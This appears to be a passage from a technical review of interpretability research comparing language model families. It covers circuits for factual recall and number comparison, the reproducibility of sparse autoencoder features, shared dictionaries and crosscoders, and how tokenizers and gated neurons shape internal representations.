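| OPT-1.3B (England only) | 24 | 20 | 0.10 |

The step recurs in GPT-2 and Llama 2, but at different depths, and Lv and colleagues had to find the relevant layer separately in each model. The lower cosines are also less impressive than they look, because they were computed after projecting the constant vector onto the plane containing the country's and capital's vectors. A random direction in a plane has a cosine above 0.66 with any given direction in it more than a quarter of the time, and layer 15 was the best match among GPT-2 medium's 24 layers.

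OPT was an exception. After "The capital of England is", its MLP pushed the prediction towards "not" and hardly towards "London". "London" became more likely only because "England" became less likely. In Llama 2, attention heads in the final layer made the right answer more likely, whereas in the smaller models they made it less likely.

Even within GPT-2 small, the components depended on the kind of fact. The model used the same broad process to recall capitals and to name the company behind a product, but one of the two main heads for capitals was inactive in the product task.

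Lv and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Choe and colleagues, because the two studies examined different tokens. Models could process the subject differently and still retrieve the answer in a similar way at the end. Park and Jo's tracing supports this, since all four of their models also had a late site at the answer position, where attention accounted for most of the effect. However, Lv and colleagues did not include a Qwen model.

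### Comparing two numbers

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". All six were right at least 98% of the time. To find the components responsible, they swapped the two numbers, which reverses the answer, and then patched one attention head at a time at the last token of the prompt. An effect of 0.37 means patching the head closed 37% of the gap between the model's scores on the two prompts.

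They also checked when the answer became visible in the residual stream, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most.

| Model | Layers | Layer of top head | Effect of top head | Effect of next head | Answer visible before the top head's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
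| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Yes, from about layer 18 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, Bhardia and colleagues traced a circuit from attention heads to neurons. A head in layer 20 feeds two heads in layer 24. One of these feeds a neuron in layer 30 that promotes "Yes", and the other feeds a neuron in layer 31 that promotes "No". Qwen3-1.7B has a similar arrangement, though more heads contribute to its neurons. In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the answer was already present before the most influential head, so this head seems to amplify a result that other components produced.

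The full Qwen circuit is well supported in only two of the four models, although Bhardia and colleagues report that it is consistent in all four. Patching the strongest link into the main heads closed 15% of the gap in Qwen2.5-3B and 25% in Qwen3-1.7B. In the other two models, no link closed more than about 6%. All four models have one or two influential heads about three-fifths to two-thirds of the way through the model.

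The contrast with the other families is also less clear than the paper suggests. It describes processing in both Llama and Gemma as spread over many heads. This fits Gemma, but Llama's top head stands out from the next one more than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The Llama and Gemma models were instruction-tuned, and Llama's tokenizer splits digits differently. Principal component analysis can also miss a signal that accounts for little of the variation, so the answer may be present earlier in Qwen too.

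Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". They found that a head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's position, where the model represents each number along its own direction. Twelve neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the two numbers. Some respond only when the numbers are in a particular range, and others combine these partial comparisons into an overall answer.

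In this prompt, the model has therefore finished the comparison by layer 15, before the layer-18 head that Bhardia and colleagues identified. They searched for heads only at the last token, so their head may collect an answer that the model had worked out at an earlier token. Alternatively, the model may use different components for the two prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one version of a task often failed to explain the same model's behaviour on another, which makes this second explanation plausible. Researchers need to know how much a circuit changes between prompts in one model before they attribute a difference to the model family.

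### The same algorithm with different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues found earlier evidence that components can change while the algorithm stays the same. They tracked Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The models solve this in stages. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this to reduce later heads' attention to "John". Name-mover heads then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

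In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Another head continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" until near the end of training, when a head six layers deeper took over that role. Performance stayed stable while the heads changed roles.

To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each stage depended on the expected heads. They ablated those heads and divided the resulting effect by that of ablating every component that could influence the stage. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the total effect, and the name-mover and copy-suppression heads together accounted for more than 70%. These shares remained stable through training and were also high in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

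Pythia-160M did not use one type of head that the larger models used to detect repetition, and larger models tended to have larger circuits. All the models shared a design, tokenizer and training text, so the comparison is good evidence about size but not about other families. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) also found partial agreement across sizes when it used small models' circuits to predict those of larger models in the same family. The predictions worked best from Llama 3 1B to 3B, and less well for larger gaps in size and for Qwen2.5.

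Agreement was much weaker across families. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the same name task on Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP subnetworks. Every word in the prompts was a single token in all three models, so tokenization can't explain the weaker agreement. Xu chose groups of heads by where they attend, ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points.

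| Heads ablated | Pythia-1B | OLMo-1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head mattered most in each model. Xu found a similar difference between models on a task where the model had to complete a year with a later one. Ablating the heads that seemed specific to this task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 1 in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE.

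The Pythia result seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which name-mover heads were central. This may be because Xu selected heads only by their attention, while Tigges and colleagues also required that ablating a head hurt performance. Other heads may also compensate for the ablated ones. When Xu ablated the name-mover and S-inhibition heads in Pythia together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one.

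### Same behaviour, same algorithm, same parts

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three levels: functional (behaviour), algorithmic (algorithm) and implementation (parts). When one of Pythia-160M's name-mover heads dropped out, the model kept its behaviour and algorithm, but its parts had changed.

Models can also represent the same concepts but process them in different layers. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared a Qwen and a DeepSeek model on computer code. Both had circuits for mostly the same concepts, but processing was most concentrated around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. With only two models, the study can't show whether design, training text or the random seed caused the difference.

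Most of the evidence that model families differ is about their components. The six models that compared four-digit numbers behaved almost identically, but differed in where the answer appeared and how many heads carried it. These differences don't show that the models use different algorithms, because a model could carry out the same steps with one head or thirty. Hindupur and colleagues' account of Qwen suggests a better test. Researchers could look in Llama 3, at the second number's position, for a direction that represents each number, then change the activations along those directions. If Llama's answer flipped when Qwen's would, the two models would probably share an algorithm, even if different heads and neurons carried it out.

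## Do features found by sparse autoencoders transfer better than neurons?

Two models can represent the same feature without having matching neurons. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent features as directions that can combine many neurons, so their latents might recur across models even when individual neurons don't. But each SAE is also trained separately, so a replication can fail because of differences in SAE training as well as differences between the models.

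### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. It turns each activation vector x into a long list of latent activations z, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

Each row of the encoder matrix E determines when one latent is active. The corresponding column of the decoder matrix D is the direction that this latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The vectors e and d are constants, and σ sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

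‖x − x̂‖² + α S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty, often the sum of the latent activations, that discourages the SAE from using many latents at once, and α sets the penalty's strength. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest latent activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Training the SAE doesn't change the language model.

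A direction might recur across models even when a neuron doesn't. For example, suppose model A has one neuron for French text and one for legal text. In model B, one neuron's activation is 0.7 times the French signal plus 0.7 times the legal signal, and another's is 0.7 times French minus 0.7 times legal. If the two signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, A's French neuron has a correlation of only about 0.71 with either of B's neurons. Adding B's two neurons together cancels the legal signal, so their sum correlates perfectly with A's French neuron.

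An SAE should learn that sum because it is trained to be sparse. To reconstruct B's activations on a non-legal French text, a dictionary with a French direction needs one latent, while one whose directions match B's neurons needs two.

Real models seem to hold much of the same information, mixed differently across their coordinates. *SharedSAE* compared the residual streams of four models from different families. When it matched single coordinates, the median best correlation was only 0.14. A linear map, which can combine all the coordinates, predicted an average of 61% of the variance in one model's stream from another's. There is no reason to expect individual residual-stream coordinates to match across models, so the gap between the two results would probably be smaller for MLP neurons.

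### Two SAEs of the same model disagree

If SAEs simply uncovered the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed.

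One study paired the latents of two SAEs trained with different random seeds one to one, once by their encoder vectors and once by their decoder vectors. It counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE still had no partner in any of the other eight.

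At least some of the unshared latents are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict its activity with 87% accuracy. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. Someone who didn't find this latent in a new language model might attribute its absence to that model, although a second SAE of the original model would have missed it too.

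The overlap between SAEs depends heavily on their type. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more active latents per token, and more overlap with longer training or with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred, but they used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty. Another positive result, which matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, used SAEs that started from the same random seed.

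Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and compared each latent in one SAE with the latents in the other 95. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than 42% partly because they compared only decoder vectors, which is an easier test. They also compared several types of SAE with 16,384 latents each:

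| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of runs | Latents in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several levels of sparsity, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. In this comparison, the SAE types that reconstruct the activations better have fewer latents recurring in nearly every run. A replication rate for SAE latents therefore means little unless we know the SAE type.

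Unstable latents, which rarely reappear, also matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed groups of latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents mentioned word fragments far more often (39% against 11%), while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases.

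Latents may often be unstable across seeds because different sets of latents can describe the same activations equally well. Individual unstable latents differ between SAEs, but together they cover nearly the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 with their own directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. They recovered the features in the plane only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

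In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. A high-scoring description is therefore weaker evidence than recurrence that a latent reflects something the model learned.

More data makes latents more reproducible, but not completely. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on 5 million reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents closely matched that SAE's latents. With 50 million, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore almost no evidence that individual latents are reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents remained unstable even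 after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will converge on the same latents as the amount of data grows, provided that several conditions hold, including that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The artificial plane shows how that condition can fail, in which case no amount of data would guarantee that the two SAEs learn the same latents.

### Matching SAEs from different models

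Cosine similarity can't compare latents from different models, so researchers correlate their activations on the same text, as they do for neurons.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether two models arrange their features similarly. They paired each latent with its most correlated counterpart in the other model, then compared the two sets of decoder vectors using two measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA finds the linear combinations in each set that correlate best with each other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether features that are close together in one model, such as "king" and "queen", are also close together in the other. Similarity was far higher with these pairs than with random ones, both for the models' middle layers and for groups of latents about a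 single subject, such as emotions.

This result applies to a selected group of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, which raised the scores considerably. They kept only pairs that shared a word among their five strongest tokens, and removed cases where several latents had the same partner. Each of their four main comparisons was also between two models from one developer with the same tokenizer, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

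*Towards Universality* (Junxuan Wang and colleagues, 2024) used SAEs to identify corresponding features in a transformer and a Mamba model. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state, so features that appear in both models can't depend on attention in particular.

SAE latents match less closely across model families than within one model. *SharedSAE* matched each latent in one model's SAE to the most correlated latent in another's, using four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The median correlation was about 0.45, compared with 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different seeds. The typical best match is therefore well short of perfect even within one model. The further drop to 0.45 suggests that the models themselves also differ, though the seed comparison covers only one pair of SAEs.

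### Moving an SAE from a small model to a larger one

Model stitching uses a simple map between two models' residual streams to transfer features from one to the other, which avoids training an SAE on each model. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to three pairs: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, the researchers trained one map from the smaller model to the larger (P↑) and another back (P↓). Each map multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and the training objective favored maps that undo each other.

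To use the small model's SAE on the large model, they map an activation down, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up. Since both maps are linear apart from the constants, the three steps amount to a new SAE for the large model, with the weights

E′ = E P↓ and D′ = P↑ D

The maps carry over much of the information, but not everything the larger model represents. When GPT-2 medium's later layers received a mapped activation from GPT-2 small, the prediction error was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. Mapping from Gemma 2 2B to 9B gave an error of 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 for 2B and 2.36 for 9B).

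The transferred SAEs were also imperfect. In the Gemma pair, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 21% in the small model to 42% in the large one. A transferred SAE can use only as many dimensions as the small model has, so it misses whatever the larger model stores in its remaining dimensions. Transferred SAEs were still a good starting point in the Pythia pair, where training from one reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch.

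Chen and colleagues compared how well structural and semantic latents transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, for instance turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a latent structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. They then correlated each latent's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction before and after transfer. Structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly, as we might expect if larger models add specialised features that smaller ones lack.

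In the few cases tested, latents with a known function kept it after transfer. Two latents in GPT-2 small wrote strongly into the null space of the unembedding, as entropy neurons do, and still did after transfer to GPT-2 medium. In both models, another latent increased one head's attention to the first token, which in effect switches the head off. But in GPT-2 medium, this latent also had the opposite effect, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

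The maps could also transfer steering vectors between models. These are directions that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Vectors that made one Gemma model answer in a particular language worked almost as well in the other model for some languages but hardly at all for others. The models in each of the three pairs share a tokenizer and belong to the same family, so these experiments show transfer only across sizes.

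### One dictionary for several models

Other researchers train a single dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* did this for Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using text windows aligned across their tokenizers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share 32,768 latents. Latent 500, for example, is supposed to mean the same thing in every model, even though it corresponds to a different direction in each.

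During training, each model's encoder scores every latent for the current piece of text. The method scales the four sets of scores to equal size, so that no model dominates, and adds them. The 128 latents with the highest totals become active in all four models. Half of the time, the method instead selects latents using only one randomly chosen model's scores, so that each model learns to work without the others. Each decoder must then rebuild its model's activations from that model's latent activations, and also from those of every other model.

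The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance when each model selected its own latents, compared with 83.1% for a separate SAE per model. The median correlation between a latent's activations in two models was 0.79, about 1.8 times that for latents matched between SAEs after separate training. Each model independently selected 128 latents per token, and on a typical token all four models had 59 in common, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

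Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, used four source models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B. For each model, they first trained a pair of linear adapters that translate its activations into a common space and back. They then trained one SAE on the common space, without labeling which model each activation came from.

This SAE has 32 active latents per token. For each pair of models, the researchers divided the number of latents active in both by the number active in either. This overlap was between 0.59 and 0.61, so about 24 of the 32 latents were the same. They then froze everything and added OLMo-2-7B by training adapters for it alone. Its overlap with the other models was 0.60 to 0.61, as high as the overlap among those models.

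### Does training for agreement create it?

High agreement between models is less surprising if training rewarded it. In *SharedSAE*, each model's latents had to reconstruct the other models' activations. Kim and colleagues trained their adapters to map each text to nearby points in a shared space, whichever model processed it, so an SAE on that space would naturally activate similar latents. They fitted OLMo's adapter to the average position of the other four models, so its equally high overlap was almost inevitable.

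If all the models must use the same active latents during the test, their activations will correlate partly because they are zero in the same places. This false agreement is easy to check for, because letting each model select its own latents removes it. The table shows how much difference that makes. SPARC, an earlier method for shared dictionaries, selects latents jointly throughout training.

| Dictionary | Median correlation, latents selected jointly | Median correlation, each model selects alone |
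|---|---|---|
| *SharedSAE* | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

SPARC looks better than SharedSAE, but not when each model selects its latents separately. Its median agreement is then zero, mostly because many latents are rarely active. Agreement is still fairly good for the latents that all four models use frequently.

Selection alone doesn't remove the effect of training on the encoders, however. Suppose model A relies on a feature for legal text, while model B only contains enough information to tell legal text from other text. Training could give B's encoder a direction that picks out legal text, and its activations would correlate well with A's even if B never used that direction.

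Other results show that some of the agreement was there before training. A linear map between two of the models already predicts most of the variance. In an earlier version of the experiment, *SharedSAE* stopped requiring latents to reconstruct other models' activations, and the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The number of a latent's 50 strongest positions that all the models shared fell from 20 to 10. So the requirement creates much of the agreement but not all of it, though joint selection still pushed the models toward agreement in that test.

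Adding new models gives further but limited evidence of transfer. *SharedSAE* held out each of the four models in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, and fitted only an encoder and decoder for the missing one. The held-out models reached an average of 98% of the explained variance of their own SAEs. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer not represented in the original group, reached 101%. The new model's encoder still learned from the latents that the original models selected, so its agreement with them is again partly a product of training. But the new model had no influence on the dictionary's contents, so its close fit to them is still informative.

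The evidence is weaker for properties that training didn't reward. The decoder vectors are arranged more similarly than chance on both of Lan and colleagues' measures, but only moderately (0.34 against 0.17 for SVCCA, and 0.31 against zero for RSA). *SharedSAE* also scored how closely each latent is tied to the model's input and to its output, and these scores had correlations of 0.52 and 0.48, respectively, across pairs of models. The paper concludes that the latents have related but not equivalent functions in different models.

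Descriptions transferred better. Those that clearly fitted a latent in at least one model had an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across all four models, compared with 0.98 in the models where they clearly fitted. But only about 17% of a sample of 100 latents had such a description, so most of the dictionary has no reliable label in any model.

Kim and colleagues tested function more directly. They took one model's activation for the last token, halfway through its layers, translated it into a second model's format, and ran the second model's later layers on the result. The predicted token matched the second model's usual prediction 72–88% of the time, which was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points more often than the two models normally agree. Since nobody had trained those layers on translated activations, the translation must preserve much of the information they use. This doesn't show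 that any particular latent has the same effect in both models.

Kim and colleagues' choice of models also limits the result. Before training, they tested whether a linear map could match each candidate's activations to Llama's and kept only the models that passed. The map matched at least 90% of texts correctly for the models they kept and at most 5% for those they rejected. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore typical of models already known to align.

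A good control for both methods would include one model with random weights. If its latents agreed with the other models' latents almost as well as those agreed with each other, the autoencoder's training would be creating most of the agreement. Ablating the same latent in each model and comparing how each token's prediction changes would show whether the models use it in the same way.

### Dictionaries that look for differences

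Shared dictionaries may also hide differences between models, because a latent that only one model uses does little to improve them. Close inspection of the *SharedSAE* latents that seemed most specific to one model found only 24, out of 32,768 in the dictionary, that responded in a single model, 21 of them in Gemma. The four models may have very few features of their own, or the method may rarely find such features.

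To find differences between models, researchers more often use crosscoders. A crosscoder is also trained on several models' activations at once, and it has a separate decoder for each model. If a latent's decoder vector is long for one model and close to zero for another, the latent may represent something that only the first model has. Most of this work compared a model with its own fine-tuned version until Jiralerspong and Bricken extended it to models from different families in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*.

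Differences that a crosscoder finds between models also need checking. *SharedSAE* trained a crosscoder on its four models, and the crosscoder explained 68–69% of the variance in three of them but only 23% in Gemma, whose activations are on a very different scale. Such a dictionary would probably miss many of Gemma's features even if Gemma represented them exactly as the other models do.

The two approaches err in opposite directions, so using both on the same models would be more informative. A latent is a much better candidate for a real difference between models if it is specific to one model in a crosscoder and a shared dictionary also fails to find it in the others.

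### Are neurons a worse basis to begin with?

Many researchers turned to SAEs because they expected that it would take far too many neurons to explain a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this expectation in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the smallest set of units that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". To test a set, they fixed all the other units at their average activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained.

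About 200 MLP neurons preserved nearly all of it, about as many as the number of SAE latents needed. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream, instead of the neurons in its hidden layer. Switching to the hidden layer made the sets needed about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each unit's importance closed the rest of the gap. Results for Gemma 2 2B and 9B also support this conclusion.

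Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that an earlier study had found in a different model using a method related to SAEs. Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the answer in the expected way. In most of 50 similar questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could make the model name the state instead of its capital. The match with the earlier study is encouraging, but Arora and colleagues knew which groups to expect when they chose the 23 neurons.

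This weakens the case for abandoning neurons when studying a single model. Neurons are part of the model, so they have no reconstruction error, and they don't change when someone trains another SAE. But Arora and colleagues didn't test whether the same neurons, or matching ones, serve these functions in other models. The neurons in a small Llama circuit could correspond to Qwen neurons that mix features quite differently.

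Mapped directions have a clearer advantage over neurons for carrying a probe or a description from one model to another. Kim and colleagues trained simple classifiers for nine properties of text, such as toxicity and sentiment, on the common space of their four source models. Without further training, the classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.96 on OLMo, compared with 0.97 on the source models. Nothing comparable exists for single neurons, because most have no usable counterpart in another model.

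It is less clear that an individual latent recurs more often than an individual neuron, because the published figures differ in their matching rules, numbers of candidates and parts of the model. A fair test could use the copies of Pythia that differ only in their seed. Researchers would train several SAEs on each copy, match MLP neurons and SAE latents from the same layer by the same rule, and subtract a baseline of random directions from both. Training several SAEs per copy matters most, because it would separate differences between the language models from differences that appear between any two SAEs, even two trained on the same copy.

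## When a finding fails to transfer, is the model or the measurement responsible?

Suppose a neuron in Llama 3 responds to numbers near 18, and a search of Qwen2.5 finds nothing similar. The search may have missed a similar neuron. If Qwen2.5 does lack one, the comparison can't show which difference between the models is responsible, because model families differ in several ways at once. Adding more public families doesn't help much.

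### A comparison that could isolate a cause

To measure the effect of one factor, researchers could train several copies of a model from different seeds, then several copies of a second version that differs only in that factor. Copies of the same version already disagree to some extent, so the effect of the factor is the extra disagreement between versions A and B:

effect = (m_AA + m_BB) / 2 − m_AB

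where m is the average share of neurons that match between two copies of A, two copies of B, or one of each. Four copies of each version give 6 pairs of A, 6 pairs of B and 16 mixed pairs. If 5% of neurons match within A, 4% within B and 3% between them, the factor costs 1.5 percentage points. Someone who had only the mixed pairs might blame the factor for all the unmatched neurons.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, training mixture and initial weights but different tokenizers. They could not hold everything else fixed, however. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but tokens are longer in some vocabularies, so this came to about 471 gigabytes of text for the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer and about 100 for one whose tokens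 are single bytes. Giving every model the same text would have meant different numbers of training steps.

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares 25 pairs of training runs whose tokenizers differ in one design choice. The largest effect came from building the tokenizer on English text alone, which raised prediction error across 31 languages. Differences in language neurons between model families could therefore partly reflect the languages each tokenizer was built for.

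Altıntaş and colleagues tested their models' behaviour, for example on misspelled questions, but not their neurons. The models use 14 tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2, so they would be well suited to the matching procedure that Dravid and colleagues used on public families. The test would also need copies trained from other seeds, because models that start from the same weights may match unusually well.

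### Numbers split into digits

The best evidence about tokenizers comes from arithmetic. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 have a single token for each number up to 999, while Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen models use one token per digit. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) points out that early Llama models also used one token per digit, so tokenization can change within a family. After "347 + 231 =", Llama 3 has to produce "578" in one step, whereas Gemma 2 first has to produce only "5".

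In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of MLP neurons that each handle one digit of the answer. For each digit position, they selected the neurons whose activations best distinguished the sums at that position, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then replaced one group's activations with those from a run on a different problem. For example, copying the units group's activations from "261 + 512 =" (773) into "347 + 231 =" (578) should change the answer to 573.

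In Llama 3 8B, only the intended digit of the answer changed in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In OLMo 2 7B, the figures were 44%, 54% and 51.5%. The finding therefore replicated across two developers' models, but only for very large groups of neurons. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer studied belonged to one of these groups.

Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, had a large hundreds group, a tens group that was large in only four layers, and no units group. According to the paper's abstract, the groups exist regardless of tokenization, but in Gemma this holds only for the digit the model is about to write and, in a few layers, the next one. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found a similar division between models using probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. The probes could read every digit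 of the answer in Llama 3, but in Gemma and Mistral their accuracy on the last digit stayed below 24% in every layer.

These are still comparisons between families, whereas *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) isolated the tokenizer by training small transformers on three-digit addition. The study separately varied whether the models read whole numbers or digits and whether they wrote whole numbers or digits. The initial experiments put the units digit first, so that no digit depended on a later one. In this setup, probes could recover only the first digit of the answer from models that wrote digits, but could recover all three, to some degree, from models that wrote whole numbers. How the models read numbers made little difference.

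Public models write the highest digit first, so the first digit can depend on a carry from later ones. When the researchers switched to this order, how the model read numbers also mattered. The table shows probe accuracy on models that write one digit at a time, where guessing would score about 0.10.

| How the model reads numbers | Second digit, units first | Second digit, usual order | Third digit, units first | Third digit, usual order |
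|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One token per number | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The paper concludes that a model's internals depend on the form numbers take in its output and very little on their form in its input. That conclusion fits the simplified task better than ordinary addition, but the experiment still makes the tokenizer a very plausible reason for Gemma's missing units group.

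Digit tokens can't explain every difference in number neurons, however. In the 17-model study, bell-shaped number neurons were rare in Qwen but common in Mistral, even though both families split numbers into digits. Papers also seldom report how models tokenize numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that only 11 mentioned it, while 83 compared models that split numbers into digits with models that don't, without mentioning the difference.

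### Words assembled from fragments

Tokenizers also differ in which words they split. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early example of neurons that responded to "Libertarian" in a model whose tokenizer split the word into "Libert" and "arian". A model with a single token for the word doesn't need to combine pieces, so it may have no such neuron.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how 12 models from eight families assemble words. They split words that are normally one token into pieces, such as "poor" into "po" and "or". They counted a split as successful if the model's late representation of the pieces closely matched that of the whole word. They then copied activations from successful splits into failed ones.

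In Llama 2 7B, the process starts in the second layer, where attention carries information about a word's first piece to its last piece and the MLP block combines the two. When the words differed only in their first piece, copying that layer's attention output closed 53% of the gap between failed and successful splits. When they differed only in their last piece, copying the attention output closed 1% of the gap and copying the MLP output closed 53%.

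All 12 models had both stages, but at different depths. Word assembly took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary position encoding (the method Llama uses) and 5 to 10 layers in models with learned position vectors (the method GPT-2 uses). Model size, tokenizer, type of MLP and training text did not separate the two groups. A neuron-level claim that names an early layer could fail in a model with learned position vectors because word assembly takes longer there. Busigin and Pinter did not test whether position encoding causes the difference, which would require training the same model both ways. They also studied whole blocks, so the individual neurons may not match even where the two stages do.

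### Gated neurons and experts

Some findings depend directly on the activation function. OPT's dead neurons, for example, depend on ReLU. Gating could have a subtler effect by changing whether single neurons represent features cleanly.

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with either ordinary or gated neurons. Networks often solve this task with neurons whose activation rises and falls like a wave as the answer increases. The researchers measured what share of each neuron's variation came from its strongest frequency, so a pure wave would score 1. Ordinary neurons averaged 0.34 and gated ones 0.17, although both kinds of network reached about 100% accuracy. The gated networks still contained the waves, but in combinations of neurons.

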